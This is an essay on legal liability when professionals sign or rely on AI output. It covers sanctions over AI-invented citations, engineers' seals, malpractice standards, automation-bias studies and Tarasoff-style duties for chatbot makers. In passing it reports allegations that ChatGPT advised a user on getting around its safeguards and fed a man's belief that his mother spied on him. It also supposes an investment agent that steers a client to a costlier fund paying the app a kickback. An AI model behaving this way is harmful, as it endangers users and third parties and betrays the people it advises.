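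An AI agent can easily produce a lawyer's signature, because a filing counts as signed when someone makes it through the lawyer's electronic account, with her authorisation and her name on the signature block. If the crash victim's lawyer gives an agent her login and general permission to file, the complaint will probably carry a valid signature certifying checks that nobody has made.

If the victim files a chatbot's draft herself, she certifies it too. Courts may consider her lack of legal advice, but a federal judge in Mississippi made a self-represented man pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations.

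### Sanctions for invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since had to decide what a signature on such a brief means. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of rulings on AI-invented material held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By April 2026 it had passed 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. These counts include cases involving people without lawyers, and they may have risen partly because more judges now look for the problem.

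*United States v. Farris* is a useful case because the lawyer was honest and worked on the brief himself. A court appointed Steven Howe, who had a clean record over 40 years, to appeal John Farris's sentence at public expense. Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, then spent six hours working on its draft. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

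In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Farris's lawyer, Howe, filed a brief in the Sixth Circuit that was prepared with AI. It cited real authorities but included three quotations that appear in none of them, and it described a ruling that upheld a sentencing increase as one that reversed it. Howe admitted everything when the court asked, but the judges still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to disciplinary authorities. They held that leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work fell short of his duty. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

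The lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum appeal in the Ninth Circuit, had a stricter policy but behaved worse. Their firm banned AI and told its writers to check their citations, but Mike Sethi and his colleague William Rounds didn't normally check the citations themselves. Sethi signed briefs written by law graduates who weren't yet licensed. No licensed lawyer read the cases cited in the briefs, two of which didn't exist.

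Sethi told the court that the invented cases were typographical errors. Rounds repeatedly denied at oral argument that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. For two years, their filings must also include a sworn statement that the signing lawyer personally reviewed them, according to a law firm's post, *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*. The Board of Immigration Appeals then also suspended Sethi for six months in a published precedent, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026).

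The court in *Robb* rejected an honest signature because the wrong person had signed. The lawyer in *LNU* was the right person to sign, but his signature falsely suggested that he had done a lawyer's checking. According to the court staff's summary, the violation occurred at signing and filing, not during research and drafting. The asylum seekers still won their appeal.

The other side can't be relied on to find such errors. The government's lawyers didn't flag the invented cases in *LNU*, and in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from that case and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

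The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer to sign a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations, and the Fifth Circuit fined her $2,500 after she gave evasive answers. A month later the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' attorney fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026).

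Courts usually give more weight to a lawyer's dishonesty after the errors than to the number of errors. On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case also punishes the client, who may never have seen the brief.

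### What the signer has to do

The *LNU* judges distinguish fabrications, which are cases or quotations that don't exist, from inaccuracies, which are real cases that don't support the claim. Anyone can find a fabrication by looking it up, but finding an inaccuracy requires reading the case closely. The judges think inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run because they are more likely to go unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 in which specialist legal research tools made one kind of error or the other 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but Howe's brief came from a leading publisher's tool.

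The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the existing ethics rules to AI tools. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and they may breach their duty of competence if they rely on its output without appropriate verification, according to Gan's *The AI Accountability Reckoning*. Supervising lawyers must also set policies and train staff. The opinion is advisory, but the Sixth Circuit cited it in *Farris*.

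Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate. Testing a sample is sensible for an internal summary, where someone can still catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, but it is poorly suited to court papers because a judge may rely on any one of the citations.

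Some courts considered requiring a certificate about AI use in filings. The Fifth Circuit proposed making filers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Chief Judge Elrod explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that the court dropped the proposal because existing rules already required accuracy. But in 2026 at least one state began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

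The Fifth Circuit was probably right that a second certificate adds no legal duty, and a lawyer who signs the first without reading can do the same with the second. The second certificate might still help people without lawyers, who may not know that their signature certifies anything.

### Engineers' seals and company accounts

An engineer's seal on a set of plans certifies more than a lawyer's signature on a brief. A lawyer may sign a brief that someone else wrote if she checks it properly first. In most US states, engineers may seal only work they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", which generally means direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who merely looks over a stranger's finished design and seals it commits an offence known as plan stamping.

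In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change to the hanger rods during construction had doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak, and the engineering firm had approved the shop drawings that showed the change without catching the problem. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the engineer whose seal was on the structural drawings, and a state appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988. The engineer who sealed the drawings was responsible even for work he had left to a colleague.

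Responsible charge is difficult to establish for AI-generated designs. If an engineer sets the loads and constraints, keeps track of the model's choices and recalculates the critical connections, she can plausibly claim it. If an agent delivers a finished bridge design overnight, her review the next morning looks more like plan stamping, even if the design is good. Some states let an engineer take over another engineer's design after reviewing it thoroughly enough to adopt it as her own, and those rules may be the closest existing parallel.

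Company accounts are too large for anyone to check line by line, so the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company instead certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated whether the company's internal controls work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires them to certify this personally. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

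The outside auditor gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance that the accounts are fairly stated, largely by testing samples of transactions. If an AI agent records the company's sales, neither the officers nor the auditor has to read every entry. The officers need evidence that someone tested the agent and the controls around it, and the auditor needs enough evidence of her own to support an opinion.

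### Why the signer must be able to refuse

These certificates protect outsiders mainly because the signer can refuse to sign. An investor learns something from a clean audit opinion because the auditor could have qualified it or resigned, and a US public company must publicly disclose an auditor's departure within four business days. A city can rely on a sealed plan because an engineer who doubted it could have withheld the seal, without which the builder couldn't have obtained a permit.

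An AI can also refuse, and chatbots often do. But the person who wants the signature can rephrase the request or try another model, and the deployer can change the instructions. Outsiders would not know that the first system had refused.

Clients can shop for a compliant professional too, and an employee who won't sign may lose her job. A human's refusal is still worth more, because the next signer also has a licence to lose and because some refusals, such as an auditor's resignation, leave a public record. Software could reproduce part of this if an independent company ran an AI checker that the deployer couldn't override and that logged every rejection. Refusals would then be binding, but the checker would have nothing to lose by approving bad work, so a person or company would still have to be accountable for wrong approvals.

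### Seventy-two seconds

The power to refuse does little good if the signer never has time to use it. If a professional signs 400 AI outputs in an eight-hour day, she has at most 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to confirm that a cited case exists, but not to read it. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 outputs a day and would sign the other 352 without exercising her judgment.

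Even without AI, American mortgage lenders had employees sign documents they hadn't checked. Around 2010 an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute over a full working month. Many were affidavits in which he swore to personal knowledge of facts he hadn't checked. Courts accepted the documents because they looked valid. The scandal became known as robo-signing, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion.

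Routine signing can also happen one document at a time. In Delaware, a local lawyer took responsibility for a brief with AI-invented authorities, which he told the court he had received at the last minute. The magistrate judge found that he had broken professional rules but fined only the two other lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Leniency towards a lawyer who takes responsibility is understandable, but if it became normal, a local lawyer's signature would certify very little.

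Experiments on human checking have found that more time doesn't guarantee a good check, but an organisation can at least measure whether its signers still refuse to sign some outputs. If someone approves 8,000 outputs in a month and rejects none, either the AI is extraordinarily accurate or the signer isn't checking. Adding a few known errors to the queue would show which.

### Choosing what to sign for

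A firm that can't check every output can check a sample, certify the process that produced the work, or have the signer accept strict liability for the result, as Lovén suggests.

| What the signer does | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every output | A qualified person approved this one | Whether she had the time and skill to find the error |
| Checks a random sample | The error rate in the batch is probably below some level | Whether this output is right |
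| Certifies the process | Someone set up controls and tested them | Whether the controls worked this time |
| Accepts strict liability | Someone will owe compensation | Whether anyone looked |

**Sampling** is a better use of the same eight hours than signing everything. The professional could spend 12 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen outputs. Finding no errors would give her only limited assurance. If 27 of the 400 outputs were wrong, she would still find no errors about one time in twenty, and if only four were wrong, about two times in three. Sampling therefore suits frequent errors that are easy to fix, or a trial in which the sample decides whether the AI may continue, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. Sampling catches a particular patient's wrong prescription only if it happens to be in the sample.

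**Certifying the process** makes sense when volume is high and the process is stable, but people may not follow the written process. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three Butler Snow lawyers over legal authorities invented by AI but spared the firm, which had an AI committee and verification rules that the lawyers had ignored. Sethi's firm also had rules, but he and Rounds relied on them without checking whether anyone followed them. Sarbanes-Oxley handles this better because it requires officers to set up controls and evaluate whether they work. For an AI system, that means retesting whenever the developer changes the model.

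**Strict liability** gives the signer a reason to check, but only as far as checking costs less than paying for mistakes. If she can insure cheaply, she may rationally sign all 400 outputs unread. That could be acceptable where money repairs the harm, such as an overcharged fee. Money does much less to repair the harm from a bridge collapse or a deportation caused by a bad brief.

The law often makes this choice for the signer. A lawyer can't sample the citations in a single brief, and an engineer can't replace responsible charge with insurance. But the lawyer can divide the work with software. Software could confirm that every case cited in the crash victim's brief exists, while the lawyer reads those cases to see whether they support the argument. Where the law leaves a choice, the signer should state which one she made. "I read this report" and "I tested 40 of the 400 reports in this batch"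 are both honest statements, but a reader can't tell from a signature alone which one is true.

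## Meeting the professional standard of care

A professional who signs AI work is responsible for it but isn't liable for every mistake in it. A patient or client who sues for malpractice must prove a professional relationship, a standard of care, a breach of that standard, causation and a loss.

Suppose the crash victim had a head scan on the night of the collision. The hospital's AI tool flagged a possible brain bleed, but the radiologist thought it was a false alarm, and the hospital sent her home. The bleed grew, and she now has trouble speaking.

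### The elements of a malpractice claim

The patient can easily prove a doctor-patient relationship. The hospital accepted her as a patient, so the radiologist owed her care even though they never met. If she had instead uploaded the scan to a chatbot at home, this would be the hardest element to prove.

A chatbot user might still have a malpractice claim, because a professional relationship can exist without a contract or a fee. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman asked a lawyer whether her husband had a malpractice claim. After one free meeting, the lawyer told her he didn't think so, and she let the deadline to sue pass. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of nearly $650,000, because she had asked for legal advice and reasonably relied on it. A chatbot user can often make the same argument. But the court was describing a lawyer's duty, and a chatbot company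 can respond that the user never consulted a lawyer.

Supervised use of AI adds new ways to breach the standard of care. A radiologist may have misread the scan, or read it competently and then dismissed the AI's mark too quickly. The hospital may have bought a tool it never tested on its own patients.

To prove causation, the crash victim must show that a competent reading would have led to treatment in time to help. The AI's time-stamped mark helps her because it shows that somebody could have seen the bleed that night. Causation is harder to prove when people use an AI directly, because the company can argue that the user chose to act on the advice.

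Her physical injury satisfies the last element. Someone who loses only money has a harder time recovering it when no professional was involved. Most US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship. Malpractice is a major exception, so a client can recover the value of a lawsuit that her lawyer let lapse. A user whose lawsuit lapses because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline would probably need a narrower exception, for businesses that carelessly supply false information for others to rely on.

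### Who decides what careful work is

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them took shelter. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* had a working radio. Few companies supplied radios to their tugs at the time, so the owners could argue that they had followed common practice.

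In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable because its tugs lacked working radios that could have warned of a storm. Judge Learned Hand accepted that an industry's custom usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". So in ordinary negligence cases, courts decide whether following custom was reasonable.

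Courts have traditionally given doctors and lawyers more deference than other defendants. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi explains that jurors in a professional malpractice case decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, not whether that practice was reasonable. Choi thinks this deference makes sense where a service is essential, the risk of harm is severe, and nobody can define a single correct way to do the work.

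The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight by the time her doctors tested her at 32. Washington's supreme court found them negligent even though they had followed the custom, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The state legislature soon passed a statute meant to undo the ruling.

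The gap between the two approaches has since narrowed. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law many judges follow, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that relies less strictly on custom. English law protects a doctor who follows a responsible body of medical opinion, but since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) a judge may reject an opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis.

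### When leaving AI out becomes the breach

AI could become part of the standard of care in two ways, the slower of which is through custom. Once most competent radiologists run head scans through an AI tool, an expert can testify that a radiologist who didn't use one fell short of the standard. Medicine as a whole is some way from that point. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, only 17% of US physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, though it may already be routine in some specialties. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently.

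The standard could change faster if a judge applied Hand's reasoning before the profession adopts AI. The tug owners lost because radios were cheap and available, and with a working one the tugs would have brought the barges to shelter. An AI tool might meet the same conditions where good trials show that it finds bleeds that radiologists miss. But receiving a forecast by radio did no harm, while a tool that flags too many healthy scans leads to needless tests and makes radiologists more likely to ignore its warnings. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about the tool's false alarms as well as the bleeds it finds.

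Early adopters carry most of the legal risk. A doctor who follows an AI's advice before the guidelines support it is departing from custom, even if the advice later becomes the custom. This gives cautious doctors a reason to wait, which slows the change that would protect them.

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that malpractice law would come to require machine diagnosis once machines were clearly better. They worried that hospitals would then stop paying doctors to make independent diagnoses, leaving nobody able to notice when the machine went wrong. They therefore proposed revising the standard of care to keep doctors meaningfully involved. This would harm patients if the doctors' involvement made diagnoses worse.

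### Liability for seeing, following or rejecting AI advice

Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians imagined being the attending doctor at a large hospital and talked through what they would do with each part of the screen.

The physicians worried about even looking at an AI's recommendation. Hospital software already shows pop-up warnings for dangerous drugs, and a doctor who clicks through one creates a record that she accepted the risk. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI's explanation would count the same way, so they would avoid referring to the tool's information at all.

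They were also wary of correcting the tool. One wondered what would happen if she ticked a feedback box and the patient then did badly. Another would enter only text that was already in the medical notes, because "it's my license that's on the line". A third feared becoming responsible for errors in the system that other doctors might act on, and preferred to email the medical director. Fear of liability could therefore keep a hospital from getting the reports it needs to fix a faulty tool.

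The physicians were much surer about their liability when following advice. One had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted a colleague, departed from the specialty's guidelines and was liable for the harm. This physician thought an AI's opinion would be no better an excuse. Others wanted the tool to show the guidelines and their hospital's rules beside each recommendation. Almost all would still consult a human specialist and record the specialist's view, even when they agreed with the AI.

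The 19 people were reacting to a screen that didn't respond and describing their fears, not the law. Still, their instinct about following advice matches the traditional custom standard, and research on how jurors judge doctors gives some support to their fear of merely looking.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient. They randomly varied whether participants read that no AI was involved, that the AI had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Two further groups also learned the AI's error rate.

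| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it; half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist fared 17 percentage points worse in the bleed case, and 14 points worse in the cancer case, after overruling an AI that turned out to be right than after using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it gave little protection unless participants also learned how rarely it missed things. Telling participants the AI's false-alarm rate removed the whole penalty for overruling it in the bleed case, but in the cancer case the effect was small enough to be chance.

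Participants judged alone after reading a short description. Real jurors hear experts, receive instructions and argue with each other, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose at trial. The comparison between groups is more reliable because only the information about AI differed.

The crash victim's radiologist has reason to record why she rejected the mark, and the hospital has reason to measure how often the tool's alarms are false. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports similar results from an earlier experiment. Mock jurors were easier on a doctor who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than on one who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar benefit.

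### Sharing the blame with the system

Doctors would put more of the blame on institutions. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. In each of four scenarios, an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated how responsible the developer, regulator, health system, clinician and patient each were on a scale from 0 to 5.

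In two scenarios, the agent acted without telling the clinician. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with it and wrote down why. Respondents gave organisations more responsibility than individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest where the agent reported low confidence and the clinician approved the prescription anyway. Patients got the least blame throughout, although respondents knew that the patients had consented to the AI.

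LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept responsibility when a system shows them its uncertainty and lets them decide. Their scenarios don't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, because it always coincided with the clinician's approval, and approving a prescription is enough to explain the extra blame. Only one comparison among the reviewed cases varied the agent's confidence alone, and the clinician's score changed by 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Most respondents came from one university hospital system and were judging people like themselves.

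The analysis is more useful on how to design a system that a clinician can fairly be held responsible for. The agent's confidence should be calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence it is right about nine times in ten. It should also stop and refer a case when its confidence falls below a set level. Two-thirds of respondents would not permit AI prescribing without such a mechanism.

The agent should also distinguish between two kinds of doubt. When the evidence supports several treatments, 71% wanted to see the options side by side. When the agent had seen too few similar patients, the most popular choice, at 47%, was for it to show the clinical data and recommend nothing. LaRocco and colleagues would use the same distinction to assign blame, holding the clinician responsible for a choice among reasonable options and the developer responsible for an agent that didn't recognise the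 limits of its training.

They accept that these conditions remove most of what "autonomous" usually means. Clinicians showed little support for autonomy anyway. Refilling low-risk drugs was the only use that drew more than slight support, and just 23.5% favoured it for patients without complex conditions.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

All of this assumes that a clinician who reviews an AI's work can spot its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the others received deliberately wrong advice in three cases.

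The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of the list about 91% of the time, against 76% for the second. The 76% includes three cases in which the AI gave good advice. If the second group did as well on those as the first, its physicians were right in only about 62% of the cases where the AI misled them. They often resisted the bad advice, but still missed many diagnoses that they would probably have got right without it.

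The trial was small, doubting a written case is easier than rechecking a patient's own chart, and real errors occur less than half the time. Rarer errors could well be harder to catch, since people stop looking for them. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes per case, compared with 72 seconds for someone who signs 400 outputs a day.

This makes it harder for injured patients to win under the custom standard. If four in ten colleagues would have made the same mistake after seeing the same advice, an expert can testify that the doctor's error was within the range of ordinary competence. The patient then loses her claim against the doctor, though a careful reading without the AI might have saved her. Courts that punish lawyers for invented citations haven't faced this problem, because those errors are easy to find.

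Her better argument may be that the breach came earlier, when the hospital or doctor chose a way of working that makes such mistakes more likely. All but one of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed said they would reach their own view first, compare it with the guidelines, and consult the AI last. That order leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI could have any influence. It also takes longer, so a hospital that bought the AI to save time may not insist on it.

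### When no professional reviews the advice

Several families are suing over AI advice that no professional saw. Besides the parents of the young woman with epilepsy, a Californian is suing over advice about his mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. A court that lets such a claim proceed must choose a standard for judging the advice.

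Old cases on unlicensed healers offer one possible standard of care for AI. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said a chiropractor's treatment had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that his lack of a medical licence didn't prove negligence, but that someone who undertakes a doctor's work must show a doctor's skill. New York later passed a statute that makes unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT never claimed a doctor's skill. The usual American rule makes an exception for people who say they have less skill than a professional, so disclaimers may matter here as much as they do in the Texas rules on legal software.

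Choi focuses instead on the people who build AI systems. He objects to treating an AI either as a kind of person, whose conduct a court compares with a human's, or as a sealed product, because both approaches ignore the choices developers make about training data, algorithms and testing. In his theory, the law should treat an occupation as a profession if its work depends on subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and serves a vital function in society.

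In Choi's view, ordinary software development passes that test, but AI development doesn't yet. Society could manage without AI services, so it had less reason to protect their makers from liability. He also expects deep learning experts to agree on methods more than software developers do. He therefore recommends strict liability for now. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he thinks courts should apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they have settled on a baseline.

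The table applies the candidates to the epilepsy case.

| Standard | What the parents would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's, applied to the advice | No competent doctor would have given her this schedule | OpenAI denies doing a doctor's work |
| A professional developer's | OpenAI departed from the customary practice of competent AI developers | A few companies largely set the custom |
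| Ordinary reasonable care | OpenAI neglected a sensible precaution | Outsiders know little about the precautions available |
| Strict liability | The schedule caused her death | OpenAI pays however careful it was |

Other scholars disagree with Choi in opposing ways. Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would make AI engineering a licensed profession and hold its members liable for malpractice. Ryan Abbott, whose *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) Choi criticises, would compare the AI's act with what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott argues that strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, would hold companies to objective standards of conduct, so that nobody would have to prove what a program intended.

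Choi's argument for strict liability depends on AI not yet being essential. That premise is harder to maintain now that 72% of US physicians use AI at work and many people file lawsuits with a chatbot's help because they can't afford a lawyer. By his own reasoning, courts should already be moving towards one of the negligence standards.

Of these standards, the malpractice standard for developers seems to protect users least. A developer could follow its industry's best practice and still release a chatbot that writes a treatment schedule no neurologist would approve. The whole industry could also lag, as tug owners did in 1928. Judging the advice itself is fairer to the person who received it, at least when the chatbot works out a course of treatment for her rather than giving general information. But companies might respond by refusing to answer medical questions, including from people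 who have nobody else to ask.

When an AI operates independently, the organisation that deploys it often already has a duty of care. A hospital that lets an AI agent prescribe for its patients still owes them that duty, whether or not a doctor reviews the prescriptions. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an officially authorised AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. If it passed, the professional standard would be the natural one to apply, but the AI would have no money or licence to lose. Product liability claims and insurance also affect who ends up paying.

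### The therapist's duty to protect others

Malpractice law mostly protects the person who received the service, but therapists may also owe a duty to people they don't treat. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her family, and two months later he killed her.

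People normally have no legal duty to control someone else's conduct or warn those it endangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police. Justice William Clark argued in dissent that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists can't predict violence reliably.

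The duty has limits even for therapists. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Since 1985 a California statute has limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable people.

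Florida's courts have been even more reluctant. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court refused to impose the *Tarasoff* duty on a psychiatrist at all, though Florida now requires psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police.

### Does a chatbot's maker owe the same?

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI. She alleges that the accused, student Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asked it when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She thinks OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources.

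In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has since sought dismissal of three suits over the shooting, adding that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. The motions still appeared to be pending in early December.

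OpenAI's first argument is strong if the accused asked only about opening hours and crowds. Innocent people often ask such questions, and even a therapist would have no reason to act on them. Florida's narrow view of the therapist's duty also helps OpenAI, since a court that wouldn't impose the duty on a psychiatrist is unlikely to impose it on a software company.

The argument that the company didn't know is much weaker in the lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June, but she opened a second one. The province alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police about her. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders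 release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI wants a Canadian court to hear the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It also denies owing the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist owes when a patient threatens a specific person, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI points out that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's account of how the chatbot behaved, but they also suggest that the company's systems had many chances to recognise a dangerous user.

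The case for extending *Tarasoff* to chatbot companies is that they may be the only ones who know about a threat. Users confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and a company that reads flagged chats and bans accounts has some control over its users. OpenAI can reply that it never agreed to treat anyone, and that the *Tarasoff* court relied on professional standards for judging danger, which chat moderators don't have. The lack of a named victim would also be an obstacle under California law.

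Scale is a serious objection too. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 800 people, are planning an attack. A filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would report about 800,000 innocent people along with 792 dangerous ones. Police couldn't investigate them all, and users would learn not to confide in the chatbot. This is an argument against a duty to report whatever software flags. It is much weaker when employees have read the chats and concluded that someone is dangerous, as the plaintiffs say happened before Tumbler Ridge.

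However, a duty that applies only if employees looked would reward a company for not looking. *Tarasoff* avoided this by basing the duty on what the therapist should have concluded as well as what he did conclude. A court or legislature that adopted a duty for chatbot companies would need a similar rule, perhaps one requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

Confidentiality law probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from calling the police. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chats and found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even if it does, the act lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life. Corley's order covered only what the public may read, not whether OpenAI had to warn anyone.

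The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff*. The rule that nobody has to protect strangers applies to people who merely fail to act, but anyone who adds to a danger must take reasonable care. The Canadian Press cites reporting by *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. If the reporting is accurate, the claim is more like one against someone who helped with the preparations than one against a therapist who stayed silent.

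Courts have let related claims go forward without settling this point. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide, as Dupré reported. She reasoned in part that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, but the person at risk was the user himself. Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to have that suit dismissed or paused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but its motion was about an overlapping case in state court and did not address what the company owed the mother.

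## Making an AI adviser's loyalty enforceable

An adviser can meet the standard of care and still cheat a client. Suppose the crash victim settles her case for $200,000 and asks the AI agent in an investment app to choose a fund. It picks a respectable one that charges 0.9% a year. A nearly identical fund charges 0.1%, but the manager of the more expensive fund pays the app company 0.5% of whatever the agent puts into it. The app company earns $1,000, and she pays about $1,600 more in fees in the first year than she would in the cheaper fund. If both funds earn 6% a year before fees, she has roughly $90,000 less after 20 years.

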